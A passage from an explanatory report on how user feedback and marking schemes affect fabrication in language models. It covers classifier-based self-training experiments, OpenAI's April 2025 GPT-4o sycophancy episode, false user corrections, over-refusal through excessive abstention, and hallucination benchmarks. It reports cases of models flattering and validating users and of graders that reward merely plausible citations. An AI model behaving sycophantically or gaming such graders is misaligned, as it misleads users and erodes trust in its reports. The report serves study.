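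Each of the three had learned that night from one to three polite goodbyes that the classifier mistook for approval. In one case, the user wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for less than $60, and the model bought nothing. The user wrote, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The classifier gave the attempt its top score with 92% confidence, and the model then trained on it.

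A third classifier first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of farewells and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Its caution also meant that it recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%. Four of its five lives scored 53 to 60 on day 14, and the fifth collapsed after learning from a single farewell on the first night.

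The four surviving models then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, no better than the models that judged themselves. At most a tenth of their lessons were failures, but they received only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for models that learned from the shop's own score. Kongsilp doesn't know whether the shortage of lessons caused the decline, because he didn't test a model that received two lessons a day chosen by that score.

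### Customers who could not see the result

In WebShop, the simulated user always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which a model changes bookings and orders in a database the customer can't see. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the customer, and the third classifier interpreted how each conversation ended.

Before any training, the classifier found approval after 50% of the completed shop orders and 6% of the failed ones. By Bayes' rule, approval multiplied the odds of success by about eight. For airline bookings, it found approval after 6% of the completed tasks and 30% of the failed ones, so approval was a sign of failure. These figures are rough because there were only 34 approvals in total. The reversal may be because the right action in some airline tasks is to refuse the customer's request, which customers may not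 welcome. Users could react the same way to an assistant that honestly says "I don't know".

Most of the conversations that the classifier selected during training were failures. Only 47 of the 232 it accepted for a model with 1.7 billion weights had succeeded, and 42 of the 212 for a model with 0.6 billion. In the other 80%, the customer had thanked the model even though it had failed. The classifier had identified these customers' reactions correctly, but the customers were wrong about the outcome. In one conversation, the customer asked the model to cancel all upcoming flights and called the result perfect, although the model hadn't completed the task.

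After 30 days of learning from customers' reactions, the larger model's success rate on all test tasks had fallen from 23% to 4%. Learning only from true successes also lowered the rate, to 13%, perhaps because about three quarters of those lessons concerned airlines and the model lost other skills. The difference between 4% and 13% could be chance, since each method had only three lives. The evidence is clearer on airline tasks, where models that learned from true successes completed 35% and those that learned from customers' reactions completed 2%. The smaller model did about equally badly with either kind of lesson.

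Kongsilp also compared 97 of the WebShop lives after 14 days. Models with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.81). The correlation overstates the effect of bad lessons, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first night is better evidence, since all the models started at about the same level. Among the 20 lives that used a classifier, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended with scores between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

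The models in this study were tiny and all the users were simulated. Kongsilp is its only author and works for the company that funded it. He wrote the third classifier's guidelines after seeing the second one fail, and included an example almost identical to the loafers farewell. In WebShop, the models mostly learned to complete a purchase, and a "collapsed" model was one that had stopped buying. The study did not measure false statements. The experiments do show that a few misread reactions can do lasting damage when a model trains on them unattended.

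Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's judgment only where the user can check the result, and also using verified outcomes where they exist. He also suggests learning from what users do instead of what they say. Someone who returns an item or cancels a booking may reveal an error they couldn't see when they thanked the model.

### Thumbs up for GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI had trouble with the reactions of real users. It released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

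OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this data useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings probably strengthened the shift towards sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous."

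Sharma and colleagues found the same weakness in paid raters, but here there are far more raters, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Paid raters can at least follow guidelines and take time to check an answer, while a user who presses a button may only mean that the answer was pleasant to read.

OpenAI's checks before the release relied partly on the same kind of evidence, which is a poor way to detect that a model has learned to please users. The company gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the product. Those users seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good too. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded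 well. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report an experiment that removed only the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that data contributed. It also didn't say whether the updated model made more factual errors. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who helped write the InstructGPT paper, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky. In a comment quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, he said he didn't think people understood all the ways it could go wrong.

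Before the episode, OpenAI had used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress, and the results had not been a reason to stop a release. Afterward, it promised to treat hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a release, even if users in a trial liked the new model.

### False corrections

Some users will correct a model wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. Yao and colleagues found that most of the released models they tested gave up confident answers as readily as doubtful ones when a user proposed an alternative. If a model gives way like this, self-distillation from the user's next message can do lasting harm. For example, a model that gave a correct date assigns it a lower probability after reading a false correction, and training then makes that date less likely in later conversations.

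Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't by itself distinguish honest feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. In one of their experiments, a simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, and the model soon reversed its behaviour too. This is useful when someone's taste changes, but it also lets a persistent user steer the model.

A false correction affects only the user who made it if each user has a separate adapter, but it can affect other users if everyone's conversations train one shared model. A developer can reduce this risk by checking factual corrections against a reliable source before training on them. The developer then takes the fact from the source and uses the user's message to identify which answers need checking.

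## How much fabrication has fallen in current models

Between November 2025 and November 2026, the best models became much less likely to give a wrong answer to a short factual question. The evidence for longer answers is older and less encouraging. It is hard to tell how much of any improvement came from feedback, because chatbot companies combine several kinds of feedback training while also enlarging the models, lengthening their reasoning and connecting them to web search.

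### Short questions answered from memory

The most recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test introduced by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests other companies' language models. According to Artificial Analysis, the current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without any tools. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, compares each answer with the answer key and marks it correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Only incorrect answers count as hallucinations.

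The benchmark's *hallucination rate* is the wrong-answer share from the first section of this report, with partial answers counted alongside abstentions. Its *net score* is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is the marking scheme with a penalty of 1. The measures are connected by

net score = accuracy − hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

so any two of them give the third, and with it the share of questions that a model got right, got wrong or left unanswered.

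Jackson and colleagues found that Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39% each, when the AA-Omniscience benchmark launched in November 2025. The two models' hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, respectively. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reported that all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had raised the highest accuracy to 57%. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first for accuracy, with 68%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first for net score, with 54. Except in the last two columns, the table gives percentages of all questions. Some figures are calculated from the formula using rounded published figures, so they could be off by a few points.

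| | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (v1) | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% | 0 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning (v1) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (v1) | 56 | 40 | 4 | 91% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (v1) | 55 | 22 | 23 | 49% | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (v1.1) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |

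Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. For v1.1, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others, which lowered most models' scores. The table therefore probably understates the year's progress. The company publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private. When it launched v1.1, the net scores of 86 models on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so the published questions gave models no visible advantage.

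Fable gives 17 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than Grok 4, even though it attempts more questions. About 76% of its attempts are right, compared with 50% for Grok 4, because it stores more facts. Carbon also stores more facts than Grok 4, but it leaves over a third of the questions unanswered or only partly answered, and about 93% of its attempts are right.

### What abstaining costs

Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, show how much a model can gain by abstaining more. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis reported similar accuracy for the two models, 56% and 55%, but net scores of 16 and 33. Per hundred questions, the newer model gave about 18 fewer wrong answers and one fewer right answer.

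If the two models had learned the same facts, almost every extra abstention replaced a mistake. But 3.1 Pro may have learned some new facts and also abstained on questions it could have answered correctly, in which case its accuracy alone would not show the over-refusal.

The loss of right answers looks larger in a comparison of Carbon with Fable. Carbon gives about 17 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and 9 fewer right ones. Some of Fable's extra right answers may be lucky guesses, and others may be facts that Carbon lacks or doesn't state. Fable scores higher when wrong answers carry no penalty, but Carbon scores higher once a wrong answer loses more than about half a point.

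With a penalty of 9, Carbon would average about +0.18 points per question and Fable about −1.30. All four models in Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA test scored below zero at that penalty without a safeguard. The questions were different, so the comparison is loose, but Carbon seems more cautious than those models.

A model with a very low hallucination rate can still compare poorly with others because it gives fewer right answers. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on v1.1, at 4%. Its net score is outside the top three, so it can be at most 46, and the formula then limits Argon's accuracy to about 49%. Argon therefore gives at least nine fewer right answers per hundred questions than Carbon, and at most about three fewer wrong ones. It may know less than Carbon, or it may decline to answer too readily.

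At one point, the lowest hallucination rate Artificial Analysis listed on the old version of the benchmark was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. That figure doesn't show how many questions the model could answer. A high rate can also be misleading. Fable's is slightly higher than Grok 4's was a year earlier, even though Fable gives just over half as many wrong answers.

### How hallucination enters an overall ranking

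Kalai and colleagues complained that the main leaderboards give almost no credit for abstaining. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks, now gives some credit. In version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the total, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%.

This is enough to put Carbon ahead of Fable. Fable earns 6.8 points for accuracy and about 1.6 for not hallucinating, a total of 8.4. Carbon earns about 5.9 and 4.5, a total of 10.3. If all 15% depended on accuracy, Fable would lead 10.2 to 8.8.

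However, the formula can rank a model lower for knowing more. Suppose Fable learned the answers to all the questions it now leaves unanswered and answered the rest as before. It would get 78% right and 22% wrong. Its hallucination rate would be 100%, because every response that wasn't right would be wrong, and its contribution to the index would fall from 8.4 points to 7.8, even though it would make no additional false statements. Its net score would rise from 46 to 56, which better reflects the improvement.

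Another part of the index, HLE-Diamond, consists of 1,000 difficult exam questions. Its prompt asks models to state their confidence, but only right answers count, so being well calibrated on these questions doesn't raise a model's index score.

Developers choose which results to advertise and can easily leave out hallucination. Google DeepMind's main comparison table for Carbon and Argon has 17 rows, covering programming, computer use, office work, science and cybersecurity, and none is a separate test of hallucination. The table includes the Intelligence Index, where Carbon scores 59 and Argon 50, but these totals don't show that Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience.

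### Answers that cite sources

Most chatbots can now search the web, so a model that recognises a gap in its knowledge can look up the missing fact. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with modest knowledge but a low hallucination rate may work well with search, because they can tell which questions to pass to a tool. A model still needs enough knowledge to know what to search for. In an example from the AA-Omniscience launch announcement, a model asked about MCP (Model Context Protocol) will search for the wrong thing if it guesses that the letters stand for "Multi Client Persistence".

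HalluHard, released in February 2026 by researchers in Switzerland and Germany, tests longer answers with and without search. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and generates two follow-up questions. A reply can fail because the source it cites does not exist or does not support its claims.

According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it, the best result of any configuration. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate fell from 53.8% to 38.2% with web search. The questions come from fields where errors are likely and serious, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. They also can't be compared with AA-Omniscience's rates, which use a different denominator.

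On the research questions, search prevented invented references much better than it prevented invented content. The table gives the percentage of errors of each kind.

| | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited source doesn't exist | 38.6 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| The source doesn't support the claim | 83.9 | 29.5 | 51.6 |

Users can easily miss the second kind of error, because the link works and leads to a relevant page.

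In most subjects, the models hallucinated more as the conversation went on because they treated their own earlier replies as established. Between 3% and 20% of the false references in a first reply reappeared later. Programming was the exception, because requests usually narrowed from building a whole program to repairing one function, which left less to invent.

HalluHard also tested models on 350 short questions about things that were either invented or real but obscure, such as works in local galleries and rarely cited papers. Models tended to abstain on the invented things and fabricate answers about the obscure ones. The paper suggests that a model has seen enough about an obscure work to produce an answer, but not enough to get it right. This fits the research on known-name features described earlier and helps explain why training on made-up terms did so little for ordinary facts.

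Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 date from late 2025, and their developers have released several newer models. The HalluHard figures are therefore a baseline for current models, which may well do better.

In one test, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, became more accurate but harder to verify. At the request of the *New York Times*, the start-up Oumi put the SimpleQA questions to Google in October, when Gemini 2 wrote the summaries, and again in February, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. But the share of those correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. As a result, the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported by the links fell from about 54% to 40%.

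Finding the right page didn't guarantee a right answer either. In one case, Google found the website that lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but reported no record of his induction.

Oumi used its own language model to check the answers, and that model makes mistakes too. A Google spokesperson objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Both points limit what the test can show about everyday searches, but they don't obviously explain why the links supported the answers less well in the second round than in the first, when both rounds used the same questions.

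SimpleQA leaves little room to measure further improvement in models that can search the web. GPT-5 Thinking answers 95.1% of the questions correctly with web search, and about 3% of the questions are thought to contain errors.

### Reports and agent work

An answer to a short factual question may contain one false statement, while a report may contain a hundred. If each claim has a 98% chance of being true and the errors are independent, 82% of answers with ten claims will be free of errors, but only 13% of reports with a hundred claims. Real errors aren't independent, as the repeated references in HalluHard show. A model that invents a sales figure early in a report may then use it to calculate growth rates and recommend a budget.

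In a long text, a model can abstain by leaving out a doubtful claim, marking it as uncertain or stopping early, as models trained with HALT do. A benchmark that marks each reply as right, wrong or not attempted can't record any of this. A model that has learned to answer "I don't know" to an isolated question may still make something up to fill a gap in a report when the task seems to require a complete document.

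Developers increasingly use language models as *agents*, which carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. Artificial Analysis runs an agent benchmark called Harvey LAB-AA, which sets 120 legal tasks. A panel of three judges grades the resulting documents against a list of criteria and compares them with the source files. A material hallucination reduces the score for the task to zero, even if the work meets every criterion. This is closer to how a client would regard a contract review that cites an invented clause. The benchmark doesn't count towards the Intelligence Index.

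AA-Briefcase does, and it carries the same 15% weight as AA-Omniscience. Agents work through business projects with thousands of files and produce documents such as spreadsheets and presentations. The grading models see these documents but not the external sources they cite. They are instructed to judge a citation by whether it is present, specific and well formed, not by whether the source confirms the claim, so an invented citation could pass. A developer who trained a model on such grades would be rewarding it for looking well sourced, much as Wen and colleagues' hurried evaluators rewarded plausible evidence.

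The agents in AA-Briefcase can't ask the user questions, so they have to record their assumptions and carry on. They can abandon an impossible task, but their instructions warn them not to abandon one just because it is difficult. These rules are reasonable for a test of office work, but they give a model few chances to show that it knows when to stop and ask.

Another component, GDP.pdf, tests models on questions about long professional documents. The grader checks each answer against one criterion at a time, without seeing the document. It can confirm that a required figure is present, but it could miss a false remark that no criterion covers. So although a high score on either benchmark is good evidence that a model does useful work, it doesn't give much reason to think everything the model wrote is true.

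### Which changes reduced fabrication

To measure what feedback contributed, a developer would have to train the same base model twice, changing only the feedback. Researchers have done this with small open models, as with TruthRL on Llama 3.1 8B. Those results show what a marking scheme can do, but not how much of the improvement in Gemini 4 or Claude came from one. Existing comparisons of released models isolate other causes better than they isolate feedback.

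The effect of search is the easiest to isolate because HalluHard tested the same models with and without it. Search halved the fabrication rate for Opus 4.5 and lowered it by about 16 percentage points for GPT-5.2 Thinking. A person who uses a chatbot with search will see many fewer fabrications even if the model's weights haven't changed, though earlier training may have taught the model to search well and use what it finds.

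Larger models also did better on HalluHard. The hallucination rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano and 71.8% for GPT-5. Among Anthropic's models, it was 79.5% for Haiku, 65.6% for Sonnet and 60% for Opus. Models of different sizes may have received different training, so size may not explain the whole difference. The further drop to 53.8% in GPT-5.2 Thinking is even harder to interpret, because OpenAI had changed both the model version and its reasoning.

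Reasoning generally lowered the hallucination rate, but DeepSeek's reasoning model hallucinated about as much as its ordinary chat model. More reasoning didn't reliably help, and it led to longer answers with more claims that could be wrong. Training models to reason can also make them abstain less often, as Shi and colleagues found with small models.

The clearest comparison of a model before and after post-training is still OpenAI's 2023 test of GPT-4. But that test measures the combined effect of example answers and human ratings, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

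The best-guess experiment by Kalai and colleagues traced GPT-5-mini's low error rate to abstaining. The two Gemini 3 models show a similar pattern: the newer one is almost equally accurate but gives far fewer wrong answers. A model gets most of its facts from pretraining, so a large change in abstention with almost no change in accuracy probably comes from post-training. But fine-tuning on "I don't know", penalties for wrong answers and rewards for honest confidence could each produce this change, and so could a standing instruction to be careful. The scores also don't show whether the teacher was a person, a program or another model.

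Bigger models and more pretraining are more likely causes of the rise in the best accuracy from 39% to 68% than feedback is. In the experiments described in earlier sections, feedback mostly changed how models used facts they already had, and training them on unfamiliar facts often made them worse. Better recall may also have contributed to the rise.

Developers could separate the two effects with little extra work by publishing two scores for each new model, one when it must answer every question and one when it may abstain. Comparing the two would show how many right answers the model withholds. Publishing the same scores for the version before feedback training would show how much of the model's caution came from the feedback.
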